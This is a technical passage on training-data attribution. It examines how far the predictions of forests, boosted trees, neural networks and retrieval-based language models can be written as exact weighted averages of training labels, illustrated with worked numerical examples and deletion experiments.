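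For boosted trees that predict quantities, whether predictions are linear in the training labels depends on the loss and on how the algorithm sets the leaf values. With absolute error, the trees are fitted only to the sign of each residual, and each leaf typically outputs the median of its residuals. Quantile losses replace the median with other quantiles. An L1 penalty on leaf values pulls each leaf's average towards zero and sets small averages to exactly zero. The table shows the output of a leaf with residuals 0, 1 and 5 under three of these rules, with an L1 penalty that can shrink the average by up to 3.

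| Change to the labels | Average | Median | Average with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Third label + 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Third label + 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Second label + 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Second label + 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

With the average, doubling the change to a label doubles its effect. With the median, increasing the third label has no effect, and increasing the second raises the median only until that label overtakes the third. With the L1 penalty, the first increase of 3 has no effect and the next increase of 3 has an effect of 1. A squared penalty on leaf values preserves linearity, because it only makes the algorithm divide the sum of the residuals by a larger number.

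### Networks trained end to end

Geertsema and Lu also prove that what they call Ordinary Neural Networks, which are trained by gradient descent on squared error and meet three conditions, cannot have fixed weights. First, changing some label changes the first update to a hidden layer. Second, the route from that layer to the prediction is nonlinear in the label, either because a hidden unit applies a curved function to its input or because at least two layers on the route change with the label. Third, later training steps do not exactly cancel this nonlinearity.

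A network with two weights shows how two layers can make a prediction nonlinear in the training labels. Its prediction is v × w × x, both weights start at 1, and the only training case has x = 1 and label y. The loss is half the squared error. The initial error is y − 1, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 moves both v and w to 0.5 + 0.5y. The prediction for a query with x = 1 becomes (0.5 + 0.5y)², which is quadratic in y. If w is frozen at 1, only v changes, and the prediction is 0.5 + 0.5y, which is linear in y.

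| Label y | Prediction if both weights learn | Prediction if w is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 2.5 |

In the last column, each extra unit of the label adds 0.5 to the prediction. The constant 0.5 in the formula comes from the starting value of v, much like the constant in Jeffares and colleagues' formula. When training changes both weights, the label enters the prediction twice, and each extra unit adds more than the one before, which no fixed weight on the label can reproduce.

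The third condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it requires that the trained network's prediction not be a straight-line function of the label in question, and such a prediction can't be a fixed weighted sum of the labels. The first two conditions explain how the nonlinearity arises, but they do not prove that it lasts. In the two-weight network, it disappears if training continues in small steps until the error vanishes, because the prediction then equals y for any positive label y. It seems very unlikely that the nonlinearity would cancel exactly in a large network with curved hidden units and many training cases, so the result probably covers almost all networks in practical use.

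### Comparing like with like

Geertsema and Lu's two proofs hold the trees' splits fixed but let the networks' hidden layers change, as proponents of the parity view point out. The table treats both kinds of model the same way.

| Model | Structure held fixed | Structure learned again from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trees that average labels or residuals | Linear | Not linear, because cuts can jump |
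| Network with a refitted linear last layer | Linear | Not linear, because features shift |

The theorem does not contradict the parity view. Geertsema and Lu's definition excludes networks with fixed features and a last layer fitted by least squares or ridge regression, which they acknowledge do have exact weights. They call such exceptions "essentially degenerate". That may be fair, given how rarely people train networks this way, but it is not a reason to avoid refitting the last layer afterwards to explain a prediction. The parity view is right on the narrow question of whether trees have exact weights and networks don't.

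For voting forests, boosted classifiers and networks trained end to end, predictions can be written as weighted averages of training outcomes only if the weights may themselves depend on the labels. In that case, we can't use the weights to work out what would happen if a label changed. Goulet Coulombe, who uses AXIL for the tree part of *LGB+*, overstates the case by writing that the vast majority of machine-learning predictions can be expressed as such averages.

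A network can have fixed weights without any special assumption if the labels play no part in learning its features. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025), which builds on the formula of Jeffares and colleagues, trains a network on uninformative labels and brings in the true labels only after fixing all the parameters. Since the true labels don't affect the gradients during training, the weights are the same for any labels. The method takes as much computation as that of Jeffares and colleagues, and it requires the inputs of all future queries during training. It is meant to show that such training can work at all, and the paper also extends the idea to random forests and nearest neighbours.

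Trees keep one advantage over networks, because a small enough label change usually leaves their cuts unchanged. In the first section's example of four flats, a retrained tree would keep its cut at 60 square metres until the rent of the 80-square-metre flat fell from 1,300 to about 944. Within that range, the flat's weight of 1/2 gives exactly the effect of retraining. A network's features shift with any label change. At y = 1, the two-weight network's prediction rises by 1 per unit of the label, but by only 0.5 if w is frozen, so fixing the features gives the wrong answer even for a tiny change. In practice the trees' advantage is smaller than in the example of the flats, because a forest of several hundred deep trees has so many cuts that a modest label change will often move some of them.

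### The label Jacobian

For a model without fixed weights, we can still ask how much a prediction would change, per unit of change in a training label, if that label changed very slightly and the whole model adjusted. This is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the label. The label Jacobian is the table of these derivatives, with one row per prediction and one column per training label. If the predictions are linear in the labels, the label Jacobian is the table of weights.

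In the two-weight network, the derivative of the prediction with respect to the label y is 0.5 + 0.5y, so it changes with the label. At y = 3, the prediction is 4 and the derivative is 2. Extrapolating from there gives a prediction of 6 if the label rises by one unit, close to the true value of 6.25. If the label rises by four units, extrapolating gives 12, but the true value is 16. The local weights also do not add up to the prediction, since the derivative times the label is 6 and a constant of −2 is needed to get 4.

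For a network trained to a minimum of its loss, the calculation follows the derivation of influence functions, except that it changes a case's label slightly instead of its weight in the loss:

label Jacobian = −(gradient of the query's prediction) · H⁻¹ × (change in the training gradient per unit of the label)

For the average stay of the four hospital patients, adding a day to one patient's label lowers the training gradient by 1/4, and the curvature H is 1. The label Jacobian is therefore 1/4, the same as that patient's weight.

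Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) prove in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* that, for squared error and logistic loss, the influence of giving a case more weight equals its label Jacobian times its residual, just as it equalled leverage times residual for the fifteen-day patient. A case that the model fits perfectly therefore has no influence, however strongly its label affects the prediction. With a softmax, each class has its own residual, but a case still has only one influence score for a given prediction, so the score for an image of a 3 is the same whether someone wants to relabel it as a 5 or as an 8.

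Geertsema and Lu left open how accurate the label Jacobian is for real networks. Testing it means changing some labels, refitting the whole model, and comparing the actual changes in its predictions with those the Jacobian predicts. The comparison has to cover the size of the changes as well as their pattern, because a method that always predicted a tenth of the true change would still have a correlation of 1. This is also a reason to be cautious about the correlations for TREX and BoostIn.

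Geertsema and Geertsema ran this test on small networks, changing one label at a time. Their score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average change. A negative score means the predictions were worse than that guess.

| Data | Training cases | Label Jacobian | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression problem | 2,000 | 0.998 | −0.416 |
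| Telescope signals | 14,265 | 1.000 | −0.203 |
| Particle collisions | 1,000,000 | 0.991 | −0.208 |
| Handwritten digits | 2,000 | 0.924 | −0.203 |

For the particle data, computing one prediction's sensitivity to all one million labels took less than 0.2 seconds, after less than five minutes of setup. Measuring the same sensitivities directly would take a million refits.

A standard dataset of Californian house prices records every value above $500,000 as $500,001. Geertsema and Geertsema also asked how a network's predictions would change if those values had been higher, and raised the capped values by 5% to 50%. When they compared the changes across 5,160 held-out areas, the label Jacobian scored between 0.98 and 1.00, and influence scored between 0.21 and 0.27. The approximation can therefore remain accurate when many labels change substantially at once.

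The test conditions were favourable. The networks had a single hidden layer and at most about 42,000 parameters, and training continued until the gradient was almost zero. Each refit started from the trained parameters, which keeps it near the same solution, whereas a fresh start could lead to a different one. In the classification tests, no label moved by more than 0.3, so no case switched completely from one class to another. Replacing the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix lowered the score on handwritten digits from 0.92 to 0.74.

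Pretrained language models are much harder, for the same reasons that influence functions are unreliable for them. Ilyas and Engstrom also warn that if training isn't smooth, no simple method can predict the outcome of a change in the data. A proper test for a language model would replace the next tokens in a sample of training passages, retrain with several random seeds, and check whether the label Jacobian predicted the average size of the resulting changes.

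## What the weights miss when the splits are learned from the same labels

Forest weights describe how a prediction averages the training labels, but not how those labels affected the splits. A case with zero weight in a prediction can therefore still have a large effect on it, because its label helped choose the split that sent the query to one leaf instead of another. Advocates of exact weights treat the splits as part of the model being explained. This is an omission for anyone who wants to know what retraining would do, and how much it matters depends on how often and how far the splits move.

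### Deleting one case from a small tree

The six training cases from earlier have x values from 1 to 6 and labels 0, 0, 8, 15, 15 and 15. Suppose a single tree with one cut learns from all six. It cuts at 2.5, between cases 2 and 3, which leaves a total squared error of 36.75. The next-best cut, at 3.5, would leave 42.67. The query at x = 3.2 falls into the right-hand leaf, so its prediction is 13.25, the average label of cases 3 to 6. Each of those four cases has a weight of 1/4, and cases 1 and 2 have a weight of 0.

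If we delete case 1 and train again, the tree cuts at 3.5 instead of 2.5. The cut at 2.5 still leaves an error of 36.75, because all of that error comes from the right-hand leaf. But the cut at 3.5 now leaves only 32, because its left-hand leaf contains the labels 0 and 8 instead of 0, 0 and 8. The query now falls into the left-hand leaf, and the prediction drops from 13.25 to 4. Deleting case 4, which has a quarter of the weight, lowers the prediction only to 12.67.

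| Deleted case | Label | Weight | Effect with the cut fixed | Effect after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/4 | +1.75 | +1.75 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 15 | 1/4 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Holding the cut fixed gives the right answer for four of the six cases but entirely misses the two largest effects, those of cases 1 and 2. These cases matter because it takes both of their zero labels to keep the case labelled 8 out of the left-hand leaf.

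Changing a label can have the same result. If we raise case 1's label from 0, the prediction doesn't change at first, as case 1's weight of 0 implies. When the label reaches about 1.15, the two cuts are equally good. Beyond that point, the tree cuts at 3.5 and the prediction falls from 13.25 to about 3.05. Each further unit added to the label raises the prediction by a third of a unit, because case 1 is now one of three cases in the query's leaf.

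Case 3 is even closer to its threshold. Its weight of 1/4 implies that lowering its label from 8 to just under 7.72 should reduce the prediction by 0.07. But this change moves the cut, and the prediction falls to 2.57.

As with the four flats, the weights are exact for small enough label changes, but they don't show how small the changes must be. That depends on the margin between the chosen cut and the next-best one, which the weights don't include. A deep tree has such a margin at every cut on the query's path.

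### Removal effects with fixed cuts

Even if no cut ever moved, a weight would not be a removal effect. Suppose a leaf holds m cases with an average label of μ, and we delete a case with label y. The remaining cases average (mμ − y) / (m − 1), so the prediction changes by

removal effect = (leaf average − label) / (leaf size − 1)

For case 3, this is (13.25 − 8) / 3 = 1.75, and for case 4 it is (13.25 − 15) / 3 = −0.58. The two cases have the same weight, but deleting each one moves the prediction by a different amount and in the opposite direction. This is the formula for linear regression with a leverage of 1/m.

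In a forest, the removal effect with fixed cuts is the average of this quantity over all trees, with 0 for each tree where the case is not in the query's leaf. If a tree's bootstrap draw contains c copies of the case, removing the case removes all of them, and the effect in that tree is c × (leaf average − label) / (drawn cases in the leaf − c).

The formula divides zero by zero when the deleted case is the only one in its leaf. Many forests have trees deep enough for this to be common. In these forests, the removal effect with fixed cuts is undefined without an extra rule for what an empty leaf predicts. One such rule merges the leaf with its neighbour, but that changes the cuts.

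Attribution methods for trees routinely hold the tree structure fixed even when they aim at leave-one-out effects. LeafRefit, from Sharchilev and colleagues, recomputes only the leaf values. *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025), which covers forests for data whose cases are linked in a network, gives a closed formula for what it calls approximate leave-one-out estimates, and the formula keeps the features from the constructed trees unchanged. A reader who sees only the term "leave-one-out" could easily mistake such figures for the effects of retraining.

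### Deleting cases from boosted trees and retraining

Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this assumption in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, using 22 datasets and four popular packages for boosted trees. For each of 100 test cases per dataset, every attribution method ranked the training cases by how much they appeared to lower the model's loss on that test case. The researchers then deleted the top-ranked 0.1% to 2% of the training data, retrained the model from scratch and measured how much the loss rose. A better ranking should produce a larger rise.

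Leave-one-out and LeafRefit differ only in how they treat the cuts. Leave-one-out retrains the whole model without a case, while LeafRefit keeps the cuts. LeafRefit had the best average rank on the 13 smaller datasets, the only ones where it was practical. Leave-one-out did only marginally better than deleting cases at random.

This is surprising, because leave-one-out measures the true effect of removing each case on its own. To find the cause, Brophy and colleagues deleted the cases one at a time. Deleting the top case in the leave-one-out ranking raised the loss more than deleting the top case in any other ranking, as expected, but the loss then fell back and levelled off. On average, deleting the top two cases had less effect than deleting only the top one.

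The six-case tree behaves the same way. Leave-one-out ranks cases 1 and 2 joint first, with an effect of −9.25 each. If we delete both, the tree cuts at 3.5, separating the label of 8 from the three labels of 15, and the prediction for the query falls by 5.25 to 8. This is a smaller fall than either deletion causes alone. Deleting one case has a large effect because it changes which of two closely matched cuts the tree picks, but with both cases gone, the choice is no longer the same.

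Brophy and colleagues also recomputed the rankings after every deletion. This helped all the methods except random deletion, but LeafRefit and the much faster BoostIn still overtook leave-one-out as more cases were deleted. They argue that a method with fixed cuts ignores the erratic effects of structural change and picks out the training cases most similar to the test case. To confirm that the structure changes, they counted how often each training case shared a leaf with the test case in a model of personal incomes. Deleting a single case visibly altered these counts.

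The fixed-cut estimates are still not accurate for single cases. The leave-one-out scores had a low correlation with those of every other method, including LeafRefit. LeafRefit is a poor guide to the result of deleting one record and retraining, but it is better than leave-one-out for finding a few dozen records that jointly support a prediction.

Methods that hold the tree structure fixed also did well when the researchers changed labels. They gave the top-ranked training cases a new label chosen to pull the prediction away from its original value, then retrained. LeafRefit again ranked first. TreeSim, which measures how often a training case shares a leaf with the test case and counts small leaves more, also did well. Its scores are similar to forest weights, so leaf sharing appears to be a useful guide to the effect of label changes even when retraining can change the splits.

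But keeping the cuts doesn't necessarily save time. On a dataset of about 18,000 possible pulsars, LeafRefit took 12 hours to score all the training cases for one prediction, while leave-one-out took 33 minutes and BoostIn took less than half a second. In boosting, changing one leaf value changes the residuals of every case in that leaf, so LeafRefit has to update all the later trees.

The same chain of residuals probably makes boosted trees more fragile than forests. If deleting a case moves a cut in the first boosted tree, every later tree fits different residuals. In a forest, a moved cut affects only the tree it is in, because each tree is trained independently.

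Geertsema and Lu ran a similar test of their own AXIL weights on 20 regression datasets. For up to 100 predictions in each, they deleted the training cases with the largest weights, again up to 2% of the data, retrained, and recorded how far the prediction moved in either direction. AXIL moved predictions the most on average on 14 datasets. It was best or statistically tied for best on 18, but best without a tie on only five. The table gives the average movement on five of the datasets, in the units of each dataset's label.

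| Dataset | AXIL | BoostIn | TREX | Random cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 13.99 | 7.16 | 9.75 | 1.33 |
| Concrete | 3.84 | 3.27 | 3.39 | 0.85 |
| Abalone | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Diabetes | 22.0 | 22.9 | 18.7 | 10.8 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Geertsema and Lu point out that AXIL was not designed for this task. The formula for a single leaf would lead one to expect poor results, because the effect of removing a case depends on the gap between the case's label and the leaf average, which the weight does not include. AXIL probably succeeds anyway because deleting 2% of the data removes most of the cases close to the query at once, so the retrained model has to predict from more distant cases, whatever labels the deleted ones had.

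The test therefore supports using weights to find a group of cases a prediction depends on. It cannot show whether a case with twice the weight has twice the effect, or which way the prediction will move, because any large change in the prediction scores well.

In the abalone data, deleting random cases moved the predictions about 40% as far as deleting the cases with the largest weights (last column), and across the 20 datasets the typical figure is about 30%. A random 1% or 2% of the cases has little weight in any one prediction, so deleting them should hardly change the leaf averages if the cuts stay the same. Seed noise is an unlikely cause because every tree learned from all the cases. Much of the movement probably comes from cuts that shifted, but Geertsema and Lu did not repeat the deletions with the cuts fixed, so their figures cannot separate the effect of shifted cuts from that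 of changed leaf averages.

### How far averaging shrinks the jumps

A single tree with one cut is an extreme example, and a forest averages hundreds of trees. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, note that this averaging smooths the sharp boundaries of the individual trees. If deleting a case moves an important cut in only one tree out of 100, a jump of 9.25 in that tree's prediction changes the forest's prediction by less than 0.1.

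With only six cases, we can work out a whole forest by hand. There are 15 ways to draw four of the six cases, and we grow a one-cut tree from each. The table compares this forest with the single tree.

| | Single tree | Forest of 15 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at x = 3.2 | 13.25 | 8.43 |
| Weight of case 1 | 0 | 2/15 |
| Raising case 1's label to 5: change implied by the weight | 0 | +0.67 |
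| Raising case 1's label to 5: change after retraining | −8.92 | −0.77 |
| Deleting case 1: change after retraining | −9.25 | −1.43 |

Averaging over the trees makes the effects of retraining much smaller, but the weight still implies the wrong direction. When the label goes up to 5, the weight implies that the forest's prediction should rise by 0.67, but it falls by 0.77. The fall comes from three of the 15 trees, whose cuts move when the label passes about 3.9. With the label at 5, each of the three predicts 4.33 instead of 11.5.

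The label value at which a split moves differs from tree to tree, so a large forest's prediction changes almost gradually as the label changes. Suppose each extra unit on one label moves a split in one more tree out of 100, and that tree's prediction falls by 10. The forest's prediction then falls by about 0.1 per unit. In Boström's forests of 500 trees, about 167 compounds shared the weight of a typical prediction, an average of 0.006 each. An effect of 0.1 per unit through the splits would be many times larger than that.

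In a forest, some jumps go up and others go down, so they can cancel. Averaging across trees also reduces the effect that a single leaf has through its average. Whether adding trees makes the weights a better approximation depends on which shrinks faster, the combined effect of the jumps or the effect through leaf averages, and the smoothness of the forest's predictions does not show which.

### Honest forests

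A tree can also be built to use each case's label either to place cuts or to compute leaf averages, but not both. Wager and Athey call such a tree honest. Ordinary trees are not honest, as *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) points out, and using the same labels for both steps can distort their predictions. The paper describes an ordinary forest trained on a million cases whose true average label was the same across the input range. The forest's predictions were too high near the edges of that range and too low in the middle.

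To grow an honest tree, Wager and Athey draw a random subset of the training cases and divide it in half. They use the labels of one half to choose the splits, then predict the average label of only the other half's cases in each leaf. They wanted to estimate how much a treatment helps a particular person, with valid confidence intervals, which required removing the bias that comes from using the same labels for both steps. They found that honest trees can also have lower prediction errors than ordinary ones, even though each tree averages only half of its cases. *Local Linear Forests* (2018) uses honest trees by default because, at the time, no one had proved that forests of fully grown trees converge to the right answer without some such condition.

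Honesty does not solve the problem with the weights in a forest. Changing a label that a tree averages cannot move that tree's cuts, but Wager and Athey divide the cases anew for each tree so that no data are wasted. The same label is therefore used to place cuts in some trees and to compute averages in others. When it changes, the forest's prediction changes by the weight times the change in the label, plus the effect of any cuts that move in the other trees.

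The same is true of *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016), a widely used extension that uses forest weights to decide how much each training case counts when estimating other quantities, such as treatment effects. *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning* (2024) calls its procedure "one-sample honesty" because cases switch between the two halves from tree to tree.

A forest's predictions are linear in the averaged labels only if every tree uses the same division of the data into cases that build the trees and cases whose labels are averaged. Lechner and Mareckova (2022), in *Modified Causal Forest*, use such a division to estimate the effects of policies, such as a job-search programme for unemployed people. One half of the data builds all the trees, and the other half supplies all the labels for averaging. A case's weight depends on the data in the first half and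 on the case's own inputs, but not on any label in the second half. They need this independence to calculate standard errors, and they point out that if the halves change from tree to tree, each weight can still depend on many cases.

For a label in the averaging half, the weight is now exact for changes of any size, even after retraining with the same random choices. A label in the other half has no weight but can still have a large effect on the prediction. Suppose cases 2, 3 and 4 of the six-case data are used to place the cut, and cases 1, 5 and 6 are used for the averages. The cut falls at 2.5, because grouping the labels 8 and 15 leaves an error of 24.5, while grouping 0 and 8 leaves 32. The query at 3.2 shares its leaf with cases 5 and 6, so each has a weight of 1/2 and the prediction is 15.

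Raising case 5's label by 10 raises the prediction by 5. But if case 3's label falls from 8 to 7, the cut moves to 3.5, only case 1 has weight for the query, and the prediction drops from 15 to 0. Case 3 has this effect even though it cannot receive weight for any query in this design.

If a company paid its data suppliers by weight, those whose data only placed the cuts would earn nothing, although the model could not work without them. The company could grow a second forest with the halves swapped and average the two. Every label would then have some weight but would also help place cuts, so the predictions would no longer be linear in the labels. Lechner and Mareckova consider swapping the halves to make fuller use of the data, but they keep the single division because the two sets of estimates would be correlated and it is unclear how to calculate standard errors for their average. In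 their simulations with Swiss social security data, the single division reduced accuracy little, if at all.

A permanent division guarantees exact label sensitivities for the averaging half of the data, but not the exact effects of removing a case. In Wager and Athey's procedure, the choice of cuts may depend on the inputs of the averaged cases, though not on their labels, to ensure that every leaf contains enough of them. Deleting one of those cases can therefore rule out a cut that was previously made.

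### Trees that cut without looking at the labels

The remaining option is to choose the cuts without using any labels. A fully random tree picks an input variable at random and cuts it at a random position. Its predictions are linear in the training labels, so the weights give the exact effect of changing any label and retraining with the same random choices. If the cuts don't depend on the training inputs either, deleting a case doesn't move them, and the leaf formula gives the exact effect of the deletion except where a leaf becomes empty.

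Some methods use more information than this to place cuts, but still not the labels. A tree can place its cuts using only the inputs, which *Asymptotic Normality for Multivariate Random Forest Estimators* (2020) describes as essentially a clustering algorithm. Wager and Athey's propensity trees place cuts according to who received a treatment and use the outcomes only for the averages. Because no outcome affects the cuts, such a tree can use all the cases in its draw for the averages, without setting some aside to place the cuts.

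A forest that chooses its cuts at random doesn't learn which inputs matter for the label. If only two of 20 inputs affect the rent of a flat, nine out of ten cuts are on inputs that make no difference. The query's leaf then contains flats that resemble it in ways that don't affect the rent, and the forest needs far more data to predict as well as an ordinary one.

Some forests therefore have weights that remain exact after any change of labels, but these are generally not the forests that people use for their accuracy.

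### An experiment on ordinary forests

Both retraining tests described above used boosted trees, and neither compared the size of the actual changes with the size that the weights imply. The equivalent test on ordinary random forests would be fairly cheap, because such a forest already contains the retrained models. The trees whose draw left out a case have never used it, and together they form a forest trained without it. This gives

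removal effect ≈ average prediction of the trees without the case − average prediction of all trees

In the forest of 15 trees, the five trees without case 1 predict 8, 15, 4, 4 and 4, which average 7. The whole forest predicts 8.43, so the removal effect is −1.43, the same as in the table. This calculation accounts for how the cuts move when case 1 is removed, and it requires no retraining.

Wager and Athey's formula for the variance of a forest's prediction uses the same information, expressed as covariances between the trees' predictions and whether each tree drew a given case. The formula is equivalent to (n − 1)/n times the sum of the squared removal effects over all n training cases, including those with no weight. An experimenter could therefore calculate the share of the sum that comes from cases with no weight, to measure directly how much a list of weighted cases leaves out.

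The main difficulty is noise. Suppose each tree draws half of the training cases, and deleting a case changes the prediction by 1% of the standard deviation between single trees. Reducing the standard error to half of that effect takes about 40,000 trees. This is far more than the usual 500, but feasible for datasets with a few thousand cases. Noise also inflates the squared effects, so the experimenter would need to estimate the excess, for example from a second forest with different random draws, and subtract it.

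For training cases with nonzero weight, the experiment should compare the measured effect of removing each case with the effect the leaf formula gives when the splits are fixed. Requiring at least five cases per leaf would avoid most problems with empty leaves. The comparison should cover size and sign as well as rank, since the boosted-tree tests already show that a ranking can be useful even when the individual estimates are poor.

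Label changes do require retraining. The experimenter would raise one label at a time by, say, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations, regrow every tree from the same draw of cases, and compare the change in the prediction with the weight times the change in the label. The random choice of input variables at each cut also has to stay the same, or one moved cut could needlessly change all the later choices in that tree. The experimenter would check the software on a forest with fully random cuts, because its weights should predict every change exactly.

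The result will probably depend on the data. Where a few inputs predict the label well, the best cut should usually score far better than the others and rarely move. With many weak or strongly correlated inputs, the top cuts more often have similar scores. If the weights predict the effect of a one-standard-deviation label change to within, say, 10%, an analyst could use them to decide whether correcting a suspicious label is worth a retraining run. If cases without weight account for a third of the squared removal effects, a complete list of the weighted cases would still leave out much of the data the prediction depends on.

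## Language models that look up stored training text

None of the methods so far gives a pretrained language model exact weights like those of a forest. A developer can instead build a model that has them by making it look up similar passages in stored text each time it predicts a token.

### Cases, labels and weights in text

For a language model, each position in a text is a training case, and the next token is its label. Tokens can be treated like the classes in Boström's classification forests, so a weighted average of labels is a probability distribution over tokens. If "Paris" follows a similar position with a weight of 0.6 and "Lyon" follows another with a weight of 0.4, the prediction is 60% "Paris" and 40% "Lyon".

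The simplest way to set the weights is to give an equal share to every training position with exactly the same preceding tokens, so that the prediction is how often each token came next. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, points out that a model with no limits on what it could represent would reach the lowest possible training loss by predicting these frequencies. Izzo compared them with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The two matched almost perfectly for 20% of the contexts in a sample balanced across short and long, rare and common contexts, but differed widely for many others.

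Exact matching is of little use for new text, because a given sequence of 20 tokens has rarely occurred before. A practical lookup has to find contexts that are similar but not identical. A forest's learned cuts determine which cases count as similar, and a language model's learned features can do the same.

### The nearest-neighbour language model

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) added such a lookup to an ordinary language model without further training. They ran the training text through the model once. For each position, they stored the next token and the features of the preceding context, which are 1,024 numbers from the network's final layer. They called this collection the datastore.

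To predict a token, the model computes the same features for the current context and finds the k stored positions with the closest features. It then calculates

weight of a position = exp(−its squared distance) / sum of exp(−squared distance) over the k neighbours

lookup probability of a token = sum of the weights of the neighbours that the token follows

final probability = λ × lookup probability + (1 − λ) × network's probability

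The mixing share, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses by trying several values on held-out text.

The main experiment used a network with 247 million parameters, trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, and a datastore with one entry for each token. With 1,024 neighbours and a mixing share of 0.25, perplexity on new articles fell from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 16 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. The fall means that the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 16%. The paper's headline figure of 15.79 also depends on a second lookup, over recent text in the document being read.

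Looking up training text helps a network even though it has already learned from that text. Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether a network that had memorised the text could help as much. They trained a second network until it predicted every token of the training text perfectly, then mixed its predictions with the original network's. This lowered perplexity on the validation text by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the lookup.

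Looking up text can also substitute for training on it. A network trained on 100 million tokens that looked up neighbours among 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, while the same kind of network trained on all 3 billion without a lookup reached 15.17. The best mixing share increased with the size of the datastore.

### How much of a probability the lookup explains

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" with three neighbours and a mixing share of 0.25. The squared distances to positions A, B and C are 1.00, 1.51 and 1.92, which give weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. "Canberra" follows A and C, and "Sydney" follows B. The network alone gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.40, "Sydney" 0.30 and all other tokens together 0.30.

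| Source | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Position B | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Position C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Network | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| **Final probability** | 0.475 | 0.30 | 0.225 |

Positions A and C supply 0.175 of the 0.475 probability for "Canberra", or 37%. The other 63% comes from the network, whose output is not broken down by position. The share from stored positions is 25% for "Sydney" and zero for every other token.

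If the model samples tokens from its final probabilities, the traced share averages λ, the mixing share. Here the average is 0.475 × 37% + 0.30 × 25%, or 25%. Better neighbours can improve the predictions, but only a larger λ can raise this average.

The share can be much higher for a single token. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, a passage about a New Zealand rugby team that toured in 1888 breaks off after "a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The network gave that word a probability of 0.124, while the lookup gave it 0.998, almost all from one training sentence about the captain of the same team. With a mixing share of 0.25, the final probability is 0.34, and that one sentence supplies 73% of it. The example is favourable because they were looking for cases where the lookup did much better than the network.

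Lookups are often this concentrated. *Memory Decoder* (2025) reports that they typically give a non-zero probability to only two or three tokens. With features from the largest GPT-2 model it tested, the top token gets 93% of the probability on average. Many positions can share the same next token, so the list of positions may be longer than the list of tokens.

### What is exact and what is not

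The weights in the lookup's part of the prediction are as exact as a forest's. If someone changed the stored token at position C from "Canberra" to "Sydney", the final probability of "Canberra" would fall by exactly 0.05, because the distances do not depend on the stored tokens. As in a forest, the effect of deleting a position does not equal its weight. If C were deleted and no other neighbour replaced it, A and B would have weights of 0.625 and 0.375, and the probability of "Canberra" would fall by only about 0.02. In practice, the next-closest position would replace C and take some of the weight. Either way, anyone with access to the datastore can find the exact effect by running the lookup again.

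These answers hold the features fixed. In Khandelwal and colleagues' model, the features come from a network trained on the same text, so every stored token also helped determine which positions count as close. The learned splits in tree ensembles raise the same problem. Position C also affected the network's own 0.30 for "Canberra", but the lookup cannot show by how much.

When the model generates a longer text, a stored position can also influence later tokens in which it has no weight. If position B tips the choice towards "Sydney", the model continues from "Sydney", and its next lookups may find sentences about the harbour instead of position B.

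Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, prove that a system can assign credit correctly for every token but still get it wrong for the whole text. Their standard is that when a system gives a document no credit, its output should have the same probabilities as if the document were missing. Their counterexample has one document in the datastore and two tokens in each text. For example, the first token could be X in 10% of texts and Y in the rest, with or without the document.

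When the first token is X, the document makes the second token X half the time, and the system credits the document only in those cases. Otherwise the second token is Y, as it always would be without the document. When the first token is Y, the second is always X, and the system always credits the document. Each step meets the standard, but XY is the only text that ever appears without credit, whereas 90% of texts would be YX if the document were missing. To find a document's effect on whole texts, a developer would have to generate many texts with and without it, which still takes far less computation than retraining.

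### Deleting text from the datastore

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, solve the problem of the shared features by dividing the data. They train the network only on public-domain or permissively licensed text. Copyrighted and private text goes into the datastore, where the model can look it up but is never trained on it. If the mixing share stays the same, deleting a book from the datastore gives the same model as if the book had never been there. The effect of removing the book can therefore be measured exactly, without retraining.

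This is the language-model version of Lechner and Mareckova's forests, in which one half of the data determines the cuts and the other half supplies the labels. It has the same drawback, because the text used to train the network has no weight in any prediction.

Min and colleagues tested deletion on the seven Harry Potter novels. For each novel, they measured perplexity with the other six in the datastore and again with none of them.

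| Model | Average perplexity on the left-out novel |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 17.4 |
| With a datastore that has no Harry Potter novels | 16.5 |
| With the other six novels in the datastore | 12.9 |
| Pythia, which also trained on copyrighted text | 10.1 |

Deleting the novels removed four fifths of the improvement from the datastore. The lookup also showed which passages the improvement came from. When the sixth novel mentions a mass breakout from Azkaban, the wizards' prison, the closest stored position is in the fourth novel, where a character describes being sent to Azkaban without a trial. But deletion removes only the copies someone finds, and a review that quotes the novels would stay in the datastore.

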